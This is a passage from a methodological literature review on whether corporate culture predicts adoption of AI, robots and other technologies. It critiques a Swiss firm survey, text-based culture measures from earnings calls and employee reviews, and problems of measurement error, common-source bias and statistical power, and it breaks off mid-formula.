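Under the first hypothesis, developmental culture also has the greatest potential of the culture types. On the index, its estimate is 0.21 higher than the one for rational culture and 0.27 higher than the one for group culture. If the estimates are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.16 and 0.15, so neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level. Only the difference from hierarchical culture, 0.44, is clear. The results support a link between developmental culture and technology use, but they don't show that it is stronger than the link with rational or group culture.

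Wiese and colleagues suggest that firms with a hierarchical culture, which value documentation, stability and control, may be too conservative to adopt new processes. This is plausible and fits the older evidence that hierarchical culture is less common in innovative organisations. The result may also partly reflect how the survey measured hierarchical culture. One of the two questions is about keeping to the status quo, and a manager whose firm has bought little new technology might well say that it does.

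### Whether control-minded firms use AI and robots

For single technologies, Wiese and colleagues use a probit model, which converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. A firm with a score of −1.28 has a 10 percent chance of using robots. The coefficient for hierarchical culture is 0.018, so an otherwise identical firm with a strong hierarchical culture has a score of −1.26 and a 10.3 percent chance, which is practically no difference.

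The standard error, however, is 0.221, so the 95 percent interval for the coefficient runs from −0.42 to 0.45. The share of robot users among strongly hierarchical firms could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 20 percent, which means that a hierarchical culture might halve a firm's chance of using robots or double it. The next table repeats this calculation for each culture type, assuming that 10 percent of firms with a weak culture of that type use robots and 30 percent use AI or big data.

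| Strong culture of this type | Share using robots, if 10% of weak-culture firms do | Share using AI or big data, if 30% of weak-culture firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 10% (4.5 to 20) | 28% (20 to 38) |
| Rational | 10% (4 to 19) | 37% (28 to 48) |
| Developmental | 9% (3 to 22) | 49% (33 to 65) |
| Group | 7% (3 to 14) | 28% (20 to 38) |

Only the interval for developmental culture and AI excludes the starting share (coefficient 0.503, standard error 0.211). Neither hierarchical nor rational culture predicts AI or robots. Wiese and colleagues rightly conclude that they can't confirm their second hypothesis, but this does not show that control-minded firms automate no more than others. All the robot intervals are wide because there were so few robot users. In their paper on incentives, Lehmann and Beckmann also found robots too rare for their main method and had to use an ordinary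 regression.

The second hypothesis is also a comparison between types, so checking whether each coefficient differs from zero doesn't really test it. Suppose that hierarchical culture had a coefficient of +0.2 for robots and group culture −0.2. Neither might be significant, and yet the difference between them could be. A better test takes the average coefficient of the two control-oriented cultures and subtracts the average of the two flexible ones. The published figures allow a rough version, if the four estimates are independent:

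| | Control-oriented average | Flexible average | Difference (approximate standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.00 | −0.11 | +0.12 (0.23) |
| AI or big data | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.16 (0.16) |

The difference for robots has the sign the hypothesis predicts, but it is only half its standard error. If 10 percent of firms with a flexible culture used robots, the share among control-oriented firms could be between 5 and 24 percent. The difference for AI has the opposite sign and isn't significant either. The largest gap between any control-oriented type and any flexible type is between hierarchical and developmental culture on AI, at 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.25. This gap contradicts the hypothesis, but choosing the largest of several gaps makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

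Averaging the two control-oriented cultures may also hide a difference between them. Rational culture has a positive coefficient for AI (0.197, standard error 0.136), while hierarchical culture has a slightly negative one. In the studies of advanced manufacturing technology and quality management, too, rational culture tended to go with success or with new methods, and hierarchical culture did not. If the control hypothesis holds at all for AI, a larger survey would be more likely to show it in target-driven firms than in rule-driven ones.

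Management practices in the same Swiss survey show a clearer pattern. Lehmann and Beckmann combined the shares of employees who have performance targets, regular evaluations and performance pay into an index of incentives. Establishments that used AI or big data scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on this index for managers and 0.51 higher for other employees. Neither difference was significant for robots. This resembles the British finding that structured management predicts AI but not robots. AI may be more closely tied to how a firm monitors performance than to what its managers say they value. But Lehmann and Beckmann did not hold the other technologies constant, and this alone could make their associations stronger.

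### Fifty-six tests

Wiese and colleagues report a coefficient for each of the 56 pairings of four culture types with 14 technologies. Seven are significant at the 5 percent level. The p-value in the table, calculated from the published estimates, is the chance of a coefficient at least that far from zero if there were no link between the culture type and the technology.

| Culture type | Technology | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value |
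|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cloud computing | +0.382 (0.125) | 0.002 |
| Hierarchical | Enterprise resource planning | −0.346 (0.141) | 0.014 |
| Hierarchical | Document management | −0.338 (0.140) | 0.016 |
| Developmental | AI and big data | +0.503 (0.211) | 0.017 |
| Rational | Enterprise resource planning | −0.296 (0.140) | 0.034 |
| Group | Cloud computing | +0.268 (0.130) | 0.039 |
| Developmental | Internet of Things | +0.482 (0.237) | 0.042 |

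If culture were unrelated to every technology, about 5 percent of the 56 tests, or 2.8, would still be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0009. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.002, so none of the seven results remains significant after the correction, including the one for developmental culture and AI.

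The Bonferroni correction is strict because it is designed to avoid even one false positive. In 56 independent tests, chance alone would produce seven or more significant results only about 2 percent of the time. That figure is a rough guide, because these tests involve the same firms and related technologies and so are not independent. Some of the seven links are probably real, but it would be unwise to rely on any particular one.

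The first hypothesis doesn't have this problem, because it is specifically about developmental culture and Wiese and colleagues tested it on an index of overall technology use. The p-value is about 0.02 and needs no correction for 56 tests. Developmental culture's link with technology use in general is therefore better supported than its link with AI in particular, although Wiese and colleagues attribute the general result mainly to AI and the Internet of Things.

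The negative results for enterprise resource planning software are surprising if control-minded firms adopt technology to gain control. The software makes every department record its orders and stock in the same way, and managers can check the figures at any time. Yet if 60 percent of firms with a weak hierarchical culture used it, the coefficient implies that 46 percent of firms with a strong one would. Wiese and colleagues attribute this to conservatism, but it could also be due to chance or to holding the other 13 technologies constant. If the pattern is real, it is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the second hypothesis than the robot result is, because the estimate is much more precise.

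### Whether the culture came first

Wiese and colleagues believe they can rule out reverse causation "with all confidence", because culture forms slowly and the technologies are recent.

The second half of that argument is doubtful for several of the 14 technologies. Lehmann and Beckmann's descriptive paper places enterprise resource planning and document management in an earlier wave than AI and the Internet of Things. Robots are older still, and some Spanish manufacturers were already using them in 1990. A plant that installed its first robots in 2000 has had two decades of running them, which is long enough that they could have shaped what its people value, even if culture changes slowly.

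The companion paper also gives reason to doubt this confidence. In it, Lehmann and Beckmann argue that technology influences management, because digital tools make it easier to measure what employees do, so firms set more targets. A focus on results is half of the rational culture score. If AI leads a firm to measure results more closely, its managers may come to care more about results, which would raise the firm's score. Lehmann and Beckmann say in the companion paper that they can't rule out reverse causation, and its data come from the same survey.

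Something similar could happen with developmental culture. The University of Basel's *Der Einfluss des Einsatzes von Industrie 4.0-Technologien auf die Innovationsleistung* describes a project Beckmann led in 2025 on how Industry 4.0 technologies affect innovation in Swiss firms. If these technologies make firms more innovative, some managers will have rated innovation highly because of technology their firms already had. The same person described both the culture and the technology, which adds the risk of common-source bias.

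Even evidence that the culture came before the AI would not show that culture led the firm to buy it, because an ambitious founder could have caused both. Wiese and colleagues control for whether founders or owners run the firm, but not for personal traits such as ambition.

Surveying firms at two dates would help show whether culture or adoption came first. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which compares studies of AI use in organisations, describes a French study of this kind by Lo Turco and Sterlacchini. They used firms' traits in 2018 to predict which firms would first adopt AI in 2020. Data security systems, IT training and collecting customer information through a website all predicted adoption. None of these measures culture, but the seven Swiss culture questions would fit easily into the same design.

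### Whether Swiss firms are replacing workers

The results don't support Wiese and colleagues' further conclusion that Swiss firms seem to focus less on automation at the expense of labour than people often fear. They tested which firms use AI and robots, not what the firms do with them. Even if every robot in Switzerland replaced three workers, the regressions would show no link between culture and robots, as they do now, as long as firms of all four culture types were equally likely to buy one.

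The conclusion depends on the second hypothesis's assumption that firms wanting to replace workers have a hierarchical or rational culture. But firms with a developmental culture can also replace workers. A start-up that values risk-taking might replace its customer service team with software sooner than an old insurance company would.

Lehmann and Beckmann make a similar inference from the data on incentives. They reason that technology could make performance pay more common by making work easier to measure, or less common by replacing workers whom managers would otherwise need to motivate. Since most technologies have a positive overall association with performance pay, they conclude that Swiss firms focus on controlling their processes rather than on replacing people. But if their theory is right, a positive association shows only that the first effect is larger than the second. For robots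 the overall association is close to zero, and they concede that the two effects may cancel out.

Asking firms directly whether they wanted to automate workers' tasks, as the US Census Bureau did, would be more informative. Payroll records from before and after adoption would be even better.

### Later versions and replications

The culture study is apparently still a working paper. The University of Basel lists it among its 2024 working papers, while the paper on incentives appeared in the *Swiss Journal of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. No one seems to have repeated the test on other firms. The survey by Tortorella and colleagues is the closest in subject, but it can't replicate the test because it excluded firms that had not begun to adopt Industry 4.0.

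At least one later article misstates the main null result. In *The Evolution of Organizational Culture in the Postdigital Era*, Burcea (2025) cites the Swiss study and then writes that firms with hierarchical or market-oriented cultures "lean heavily on automation". Wiese and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it.

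## Culture measured from employee reviews and earnings calls, and whether it comes before the technology

The Swiss survey measured culture and technology at the same time and relied on one manager per firm. Researchers can avoid both limits by measuring culture from text. They can use anonymous reviews that employees post online and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss the latest results with financial analysts. The transcripts go back to 2001. Researchers can therefore score a firm's culture in 2010, before it bought any AI, from what people said or wrote outside a technology survey.

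### Word lists from earnings calls

Li, Mai and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, scored firms on five values that large American companies often name on their websites: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. For each value they started with a few seed words, such as "collaboration" and "cooperation" for teamwork, and used software to find more.

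The software relies on the tendency of words with similar meanings to appear near the same other words. In a simplified example, Li, Mai and colleagues count how often five words occur close to three others:

| | share | fruitful | joint | oversight | proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collective | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| partnership | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Each row is a vector (a list of numbers), and the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

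similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For "collective" and "partnership", the top of the fraction is 4×3 + 5×6 + 5×7 = 77 and the bottom is √67 × √94, or about 79.4. Their similarity is therefore 0.97, while the similarity between "collective" and "governance" is only 0.13. In practice, a neural network summarises each word's neighbours across all the calls.

The software finds the words closest to each seed word, then the words closest to those. Li, Mai and colleagues keep the ones nearest to the average of the seed words. A firm's teamwork score for a year is how often these words appear in the question-and-answer part of its calls. The published version, *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning*, covers 209,480 calls and 62,664 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 2001 to 2018.

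Learning the lists from calls helps with business language. A general dictionary of synonyms gives only "seaward" for "offshore", while the calls give "outsourcing".

The phrases used to score innovation include "technological advancement". A chief executive could raise the firm's innovation score by spending half a call describing its new AI, even if nobody at the firm has become more willing to take risks. The five values also leave out competition and obedience to rules, so the scores are a poor way to test whether control-minded firms automate more, though they could help test whether innovation-minded firms adopt more technology.

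### Language models trained on employee reviews

In *CultureBERT*, Koch and Pasch (2023) directly measured the four culture types of the competing values framework. They took a random sample of 2,000 reviews posted between 2008 and 2018 by American employees of listed companies. Three people read every review and decided, for each culture type, whether the review contained evidence for that type, evidence against it, or neither. They also chose the one type that fitted best. Koch and Pasch used the majority view as the label.

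Koch and Pasch then took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general English, and trained it further on 1,400 of the reviews to reproduce the labels. They used another 200 reviews to choose the settings and the last 400 to test the model. For comparison, they also classified those 400 reviews by counting words from lists based on the framework. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human label.

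| What the method had to judge | Always giving the most common answer | Word list | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group culture | 41% | 43% | 68% |
| Developmental culture | 80% | 72% | 89% |
| Rational culture | 68% | 57% | 77% |
| Hierarchical culture | 64% | 62% | 81% |
| Best-fitting type | 38% | 33% | 63% |

About four in five reviews contained no evidence either way on developmental culture, so a program that always answered "neither" would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the model. The model improves most on this kind of constant answer for group culture. People also found the task hard. All three readers agreed on the best-fitting type for only 47 percent of the 2,000 reviews.

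Word lists do badly because they ignore context. Koch and Pasch's lists counted "Offers competitive compensation" as a sign of rational culture and "Very slow in change" as a sign of developmental culture. The lists came from a general dictionary, so the results don't show how accurate the earnings-call lists are, but any method that counts single words will have the same problem.

If a firm has hundreds of reviews, random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a systematic one would not. Both the human readers and the model took "No room for new technologies" as evidence against developmental culture. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the culture score partly measures the adoption that researchers would use it to predict.

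### What executives and employees describe

Executives on earnings calls describe the values they want investors to see. In reviews, employees describe what working at the firm is like, and Glassdoor (2019), which runs the largest review site, points out that companies can't remove critical reviews. However, Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) notes that reviewers are self-selected and don't represent the whole workforce.

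Executives and employees can see the same firm very differently. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76 percent of executives believed that employees were enthusiastic about AI, compared with 31 percent of employees.

Noparumpa, Saengchote and Wannakrairoj (2026), in *An empirical investigation of corporate culture and productivity using textual analysis approach*, checked the call scores against Glassdoor reviews at 106 companies. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sources ranked firms in the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

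| Value in earnings calls | Correlation with how often reviewers mention it | Correlation with how positively they discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.16 (10 percent level only) | 0.28 |
| Teamwork | 0.00 | −0.34 |
| Integrity | 0.01 | −0.16 (not significant) |

Noparumpa and colleagues conclude that the innovation scores reflect the culture employees experience, while executives may talk about teamwork to send a signal to investors. The first conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of 0.28 means that the two measures share only about 8 percent of their variation. With 106 firms, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.45. The firms also came from the top and bottom of the review rankings, which tends to exaggerate a correlation.

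The negative result for teamwork could be due to signalling, or to the word list. When the head of a drug company mentions a "collaboration" on a call, the word often refers to a contract with another company, which has little to do with how colleagues treat each other.

### How long a firm's culture lasts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Set in Stone*, used the earnings-call method to follow 6,917 American listed companies from 2002 to 2021. They added the five values into one culture score, sorted firms into four equal groups by score each year and tracked each group for a decade. The top group's average fell from 23.0 to 20.1 over the decade while the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0, which left 57 percent of the original gap.

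Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years. Some of it is probably noise, because a firm with one unusually upbeat year will enter the top quarter and then drop back. Culture may therefore last longer than the scores suggest. But a firm may also keep its score because it stays in the same business, since a software company has reason to talk about innovation every year. When Li, Liu and colleagues sorted firms by the part of the score that industry, size, age and finances did not predict, the pattern was nearly the same. Scores based on Glassdoor reviews also persisted, including at private firms.

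In the paper's introduction, Li, Liu and colleagues attribute 86 percent of the variation in culture that their model explains to lasting differences between firms, and 13 percent to differences between chief executives. On their own, lasting differences between firms explain 61 percent of all variation, and differences between chief executives explain 60 percent. These two figures are close because many firms had the same chief executive throughout. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked at 117 people who had run more than one company. In that smaller sample, firms accounted for 95 percent of the explained variation and chief executives for 1 percent.

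A firm's culture when it went public also predicted its later culture. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher when they went public scored 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years, holding industry and other traits constant, and this link barely weakened over time. When Li, Liu and colleagues dropped the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, the link remained but weakened somewhat over time. However, the median firm was already nine years old when it went public, which is late to measure a "founding" culture.

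Founders' backgrounds also predicted culture scores. The combined score for integrity, respect and teamwork was higher at firms whose founders had surnames from countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty, and at firms whose founders were born in racially diverse counties. Neither characteristic was clearly linked to the score for innovation and quality. Both scores were lower at firms whose founders began their careers in a recession. The evidence that founders influence culture is therefore weaker for innovation, the value closest to developmental culture.

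### Whether culture is older than AI adoption

For AI, the dates support the Swiss authors' argument that culture came first. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of these large American companies had adopted AI in 2022, and that the share has since more than quadrupled. The culture scores in *Set in Stone* end in 2021. If firms that scored high in 2011 still tended to score high ten years later, many of the cultural differences between today's adopters and non-adopters must predate the adoption of AI. This argument doesn't extend to robots, because some firms have used them for decades.

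This makes it unlikely that AI created most of the differences in culture between firms. But even a small change in culture after adoption could be enough to produce a weak link between the two. The Swiss firms with a strong developmental culture used only 14 percent more technologies than others, and culture did change at the American firms, which closed 43 percent of the gap in their scores over ten years. *Set in Stone* also suggests that a major technological disruption could weaken the forces that keep a culture stable, and its data end just before ChatGPT appeared.

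The findings on founders also make it more plausible that a founder could influence both a firm's culture and its choice of technology. For example, a founder who started work in a recession might build a cautious culture and separately insist that the firm keep its old machines for as long as they run.

### Evidence that AI changes culture

Li, Zhao and Bao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Team Spirit*, tested the opposite direction with the annual reports of companies listed in mainland China, covering 35,319 firm-years from 2008 to 2022. They trained a Chinese language model on 38,994 labelled sentences to recognise whether a firm used AI. By this measure, the share of firms using AI rose from under 10 percent in 2008 to 80 percent in 2022. They measured team spirit by counting how often 35 words and phrases, such as "unity", "sharing" and "all with one heart", appeared in each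 report, then taking the logarithm of the count plus one.

| Comparison | Estimate for AI adoption | Approximate difference in keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the same industry, province and year | 0.317 | +37% |
| The same, holding size, finances and leadership constant | 0.278 | +32% |
| Years when a firm used AI and years when it did not | 0.135 | +14% |
| Before and after first adoption, relative to non-adopters | 0.104 | +11% |

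The last two estimates are the most informative because they control for lasting differences between firms. They are also much smaller than the others. A typical report contained about 11 or 12 of the keywords, so an 11 percent increase is roughly one extra keyword.

Li, Zhao and Bao also found that team spirit followed similar trends in adopters and non-adopters until the adopters first used AI, and rose afterwards. This timing suggests that the AI came first, but the evidence is weaker because they measured both AI and team spirit from annual reports. Once a firm starts writing about AI, it may describe systems that help departments with "sharing" data and "coordination", which are both team spirit keywords. The team spirit score would then rise in the year of adoption even if colleagues treated each other as before. The score is also a count of keywords that isn't adjusted for the length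 of the report, so a firm that starts writing longer reports is likely to have both a higher score and more mentions of AI.

AI could more plausibly change a firm's culture by changing who works there. The share of employees with a bachelor's degree was 2.5 percentage points higher at AI-using firms than at similar firms, and the share of production workers was 4.3 points lower. *Set in Stone* found that employees whose values don't match their firm's are more likely to leave, which helps keep the culture stable. Replacing machine operators with data analysts could weaken this effect.

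American employees' reviews give a less favourable picture than Chinese annual reports. Keum and Wang found that employees who mentioned AI on Glassdoor rated their firm's culture, leadership and career opportunities lower. The association was weaker among senior staff and reversed for some of their ratings. Keum and Wang don't claim that AI caused the low ratings, and people who are unhappy about AI may be more likely to mention it.

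Given their result, a culture score based on recent reviews may still partly reflect how well a firm introduced its AI. According to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*, 81 percent of the reviews that discussed AI in 2019 were positive about it, compared with 43 percent in 2026, and mentions of AI more than tripled in the latest year. Reviews from before 2022 would be a safer predictor.

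### Using text-based culture to predict adoption

We found no study that uses culture scores from text to predict which firms invest in AI or adopt it. Koch and Pasch have published their models, which could be used for such a study. Researchers have also used language models to study AI adoption. *From the firm- to the application-level* lists a 2024 study of Germany, Austria and Switzerland that analysed text from over 1.1 million websites. That study found that AI spread between firms through location, networks and social capital, but it did not score the culture inside each firm.

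The nearest substitute is *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which predicts when American listed companies first bought OpenAI's Enterprise product. One predictor is each firm's accumulated sales, general and administrative spending per employee as of 2021. Economists often use this spending as a rough measure of investment in the organisation itself, because it includes training and management systems. Firms with twice as much of it were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year, holding industry, size and other traits constant. When technology firms and heavy spenders on research were excluded, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about culture, since a firm can spend the same amount on training people to follow rules as on encouraging them to experiment.

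Employee reviews and earnings calls also cover an unusual set of firms. Only listed companies hold earnings calls, and the median firm in Noparumpa and colleagues' productivity analysis had about 2,500 employees. Reviews cover some private companies, but Gimpl (2025) found in *The Wisdom of Electronic Employee Crowds* that most research on reviews uses Glassdoor and focuses on the United States. A link between culture and AI in these firms might not hold for a Swiss joinery with 15 employees, where the owner may both set the culture and decide which machines to buy.

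## What firm surveys can and cannot show about culture

To test whether culture leads firms to automate, a researcher would want a direct measure of culture from before the firm had the technology. None of the main studies has one.

| Study | Technology and outcome | Measure of organisation | Timing of that measure | Sample | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, US | Use of AI, robots and three other technologies | None beyond size, age, industry and pay | Mostly the same period | About 200,000 firms | Nothing on culture |
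| Deng and colleagues, Germany | First robot, 2015–2018 | None beyond size, skills, exports and similar traits | 2014, before adoption | 184 adopters | Unmeasured causes, such as new orders |
| Pulito and colleagues, Denmark | Use of AI, 2023–2024 | Workforce education, digital records | 2022 for education, same form for digital records | About 4,000 responses | Some firms used AI before 2022 |
| Coyle and colleagues, UK | Use of AI or robots, 2023 | Management practices | 2020 | 1,292 firms for AI | Unmeasured causes |
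| Hayton and colleagues, UK | Any new automation in three years | An executive's ratings of employee involvement | Same survey | 1,012 firms | Common-source bias |
| Belloc and colleagues, Europe | Use of robots or data analytics, 2019 | Worker representation | Same survey | Over 20,000 establishments | Unmeasured causes |
| Wiese and colleagues, Switzerland | Use of 14 technologies, 2020 or 2022 | Four culture types | Same form | 498 establishments | Too few robot users |
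| *How Organizations Use AI*, US | First purchase of OpenAI's Enterprise product | Past overhead spending per employee | 2021, before adoption | Listed companies | Spending is a poor proxy for culture |

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what each estimate compares. Deng and colleagues looked for plants that bought their first robot, while Pulito and colleagues compared all AI users, however long they had used it, with non-users. Suppose innovation-minded firms buy every new technology two years before other firms, and all firms buy it in the end. A survey taken when about half the firms had bought a technology would show a large gap in adoption between the two groups, but a survey ten years later would show none.

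The outcomes also come from different sources. Only *How Organizations Use AI* relies on a supplier's records, so managers' memory or pride can't affect the data. But a company that buys AI only from Google counts as a non-adopter in those records.

The British management score averages 16 questions, while the Swiss culture scores use one or two each. A more reliable measure gives a larger estimate even if both traits matter equally, so the table doesn't establish that management practices matter more than values.

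### How an unreliable score shrinks an effect

A culture score contains some true culture and some noise, such as a misread question or a manager's bad morning. Reliability is the share of the variation in the score that is true:

reliability = variance of true culture / variance of the recorded score

In the simple case, with one predictor and purely random noise, the estimate shrinks in proportion:

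expected estimate = reliability × true effect

Suppose a firm that is truly one point more innovative than another is 10 percentage points more likely to use AI. If the survey score has a reliability of 0.5, a firm that scores two points above average is typically only one point above it in truth, and the other point is measurement error. A researcher who compares firms by their scores will therefore find that a firm scoring one point higher is only about 5 percentage points more likely to use AI, half the true effect.

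Short questionnaires are prone to this problem. If the answers to two questions correlate at 0.33 and differ only through random noise, their sum has a reliability of about 0.5. The Swiss hierarchical score combines keeping to the status quo with attention to detail, and the two could easily correlate that weakly. Wiese and colleagues don't report how closely any of the paired answers agree.

Control variables make the shrinkage worse because they remove true differences between firms but none of the noise. If size and industry explain 20 percent of the variation in a score with a reliability of 0.5, the estimate falls to

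(0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375

of the true effect.

Noise in the score for one type of culture can also make another type look important. Suppose only developmental culture affects AI use, and its true level correlates at 0.5 with group culture. The researcher measures group culture perfectly, but the developmental culture score has a reliability of 0.5. A regression with both scores would estimate the effect of developmental culture at 43 percent of its true size. It would also show a false effect of group culture, 29 percent as large as the true effect of developmental culture.

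Coyle and colleagues argue that misunderstandings about what counts as AI would probably weaken their estimates, which makes their positive findings conservative. That is right if the mistakes are unrelated to management. But managers who keep closer track of their firm may also know more about the software it uses. If they report AI that other managers overlook, the mistakes would make the link between management and AI adoption look stronger than it is.

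### What splitting a score throws away

Wiese and colleagues split each culture score at its mean, so a firm is either strong or weak in that type. If the score has a normal distribution (a bell curve), the split multiplies its correlation with any outcome it predicts linearly by

√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Squaring 0.80 gives 0.64, so 498 firms sorted into two equal groups provide about as much information as 317 firms with their full scores. An uneven split loses more information. If nine in ten firms fall on one side of the cutoff, the correlation drops to about 58 percent of its original size.

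These losses come on top of those from measurement noise. A reliability of 0.5 reduces a correlation to 71 percent of its true size (the square root of 0.5), and splitting the score at its mean reduces it further, to 56 percent of its true size. A true correlation of 0.20 would then appear as about 0.11. With 498 firms, the chance of a statistically significant result would drop from over 99 percent to about 71 percent.

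Splitting firms into groups by culture score makes results easier to explain, because most readers can picture a "strong" culture more easily than a standard deviation. But a researcher can estimate the link using the full score and then explain it by comparing a typical high-scoring firm with a typical low-scoring one.

### One manager speaking for a whole firm

A manager who answers a survey for a company with several sites may be describing only the one they know. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 35,000 American manufacturing plants in each of two waves and found that 40 percent of the variation in structured management practices was between plants of the same firm. If culture varies in a similar way, even an accurate culture score for head office would poorly describe the plant where the robots are.

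People also use rating scales differently. Wang (2026), in *Whose readiness counts?*, asked 982 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to rate on a five-point scale how ready "the community" was for 17 uses of AI and robotics, ranging from precise factory robots to humanoid housekeepers. Stable differences between respondents accounted for 32.7 percent of the variation, and differences between the 17 uses for only 7.3 percent. The other 60.0 percent combines people's particular views of each use with random error, which cannot be separated because nobody rated the same use twice.

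If a different person had rated each item, as a different manager rates each firm, a single rating would have had a reliability of 0.07. Reaching 0.80 would require averaging ratings from about 51 people per item.

Managers describing their own firms should do much better than Wang's respondents, most of whom had no special knowledge of the technologies. The survey also didn't define "the community", so some respondents may have pictured their town and others their industry. Firms may also differ from one another more than the 17 items did. But some people give higher marks to everything, and that problem applies to firm surveys too. With one respondent per firm, a researcher can't tell whether a high score reflects a strong culture or a generous rater.

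The respondent's job may also affect a firm's score. Wang found that people with a computer science background rated manufacturing 0.55 points readier than non-technical people did, while engineers' ratings were almost the same as non-technical people's. If firms with AI tend to give the questionnaire to a computer scientist and other firms give it to an office manager, their scores could differ even if their cultures don't. But only 46 respondents had a computer science background, and the comparison didn't control for age or education.

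Statistics Denmark told respondents to answer for their company rather than for themselves, but this is much easier to do when the question is about cloud software than when it is about what colleagues value.

### Common-source bias and opinion surveys

Suppose two printing firms have the same culture and the same software. One manager has just won a large order and rates the firm 5 out of 5 both for innovation and for how well established AI is there. The other has just lost an order and gives a 3 on both questions. Across many such pairs, innovation and AI will appear to be related because each manager's mood affected both answers.

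If the true traits are unrelated and mood is the only thing the answers share, the false correlation is

correlation of mood with the culture rating × correlation of mood with the technology rating

If each is 0.5, the result is 0.25. That is well above the threshold for statistical significance in a survey of 498 firms, which is about 0.09, and a larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

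The risk of common-source bias depends on the question. A manager's mood has little influence on whether they report a robot, but a lot on how well they think the firm has "integrated" AI. The British management survey offers a rough check on factual questions. When Coyle and colleagues took the management score and the AI answers from the same form, rather than from forms three years apart, the score's coefficient rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. They attribute the increase to less measurement error. Common-source bias could also explain it, but the bias can't be very large unless something else in the larger 2023 sample offset it.

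Opinion surveys are much more exposed. Researchers often analyse them with structural equation models, which combine several answers into a score for each concept and estimate the links between the concepts. *Social and technical enablers of AI integration* (Shishakly, Nachouki and colleagues, 2026) used this method on answers from 441 employees in the United Arab Emirates. The employees rated their organisation's culture, AI skills and AI integration, along with their leaders' humility, workplace relationships and innovative behaviour. Culture had a correlation of 0.64 with AI integration, and a coefficient of 0.28 with the other predictors held constant. The results supported all seven of the paper's hypotheses.

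Every pair of the eight scores correlated at between 0.46 and 0.72. Leader humility correlated about as strongly with managers' AI skills (0.59) as with culture (0.58). This could be because organisations that are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others, or because employees who think well of their employer rate it highly on everything. If employees' general opinion of their employer correlated at 0.76 with each score, that alone would make the scores correlate with one another at about 0.58, which is their actual average, even with no direct link between culture and AI.

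Shishakly and colleagues report high reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for culture. This common measure shows that each person answered the culture questions consistently. It can't show that two people in the same organisation would agree, and a person whose mood affects every answer will also answer very consistently.

The published figures are also inconsistent. With standardised scores, multiplying each predictor's coefficient by its correlation with the outcome and adding the products should give the share of variation explained. The products add up to 0.94, but the published share is 0.71. Unless the correlations and coefficients come from different versions of the scores, some of the figures must be wrong.

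Even without these problems, the survey couldn't show which organisations adopt AI, because Shishakly and colleagues chose only employees who already had access to AI at work. They also had fewer than the 678 respondents they calculated they needed, but that matters less than who answered and what they were asked about.

Wiese and colleagues criticise studies of this kind for ignoring the possibility that culture and technology use share causes, or that technology use shapes culture. The criticism is fair, but the bias doesn't come from the statistical method, since an ordinary regression on the same opinions would have it too. The Swiss data also rely on one person to describe both culture and technology. However, the Swiss managers reported whether their firms had particular technologies, which leaves less room for mood to affect the answers.

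Surveys of employees can avoid the problem if they reach several people per employer. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that, among 28,007 European employees, those with a say in organisational decisions were more likely to use AI, even after accounting for their skills and job content. Confidence might explain this link, since a confident employee might both speak up more and try more tools. With several employees per firm, a researcher could measure influence from some employees' answers and AI use from others', so that no one person's outlook could create the link.

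### How many firms a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a real difference of a given size. Suppose 498 firms split evenly between control-minded and flexible cultures, with 249 in each group, and about 10 percent use robots. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/249 + 1/249)) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 is a margin for bad luck. So the smallest gap that researchers would find 80 percent of the time is

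2.8 × 2.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

That would mean, for example, about 14 percent of control-minded firms using robots and 6 percent of flexible ones. If culture is one influence among many, a gap of 3 points seems more realistic. The number of firms needed for that is

4 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 2.8² / 0.03² ≈ 3,100

With 498 firms, researchers would detect a true 3-point gap only about one time in five. An estimate would have to be at least 5.3 points to be significant, so publishing only the significant results would make culture look nearly twice as important as it is, or more.

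This is why the Swiss robot estimates have wide uncertainty ranges. The calculation is optimistic for them because it ignores noise in the culture scores and overlap between culture types. If only one firm in ten had a strong culture of a given type, the gap would have to be about 12.5 points to be detectable.

Surveying only manufacturers would be cheaper than collecting six times as many replies from firms of every kind. About 21 percent of the Swiss manufacturers had robots. If culture made the same proportional difference among manufacturers, the gap would be about 6 percentage points, and roughly 1,300 firms would be enough to detect it.

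### Causes that nobody measured

More firms don't help if the comparison leaves out something that affects both culture and technology. On average, the estimate is then

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of the omitted cause on adoption × difference in the omitted cause between the cultures)

or, in symbols,

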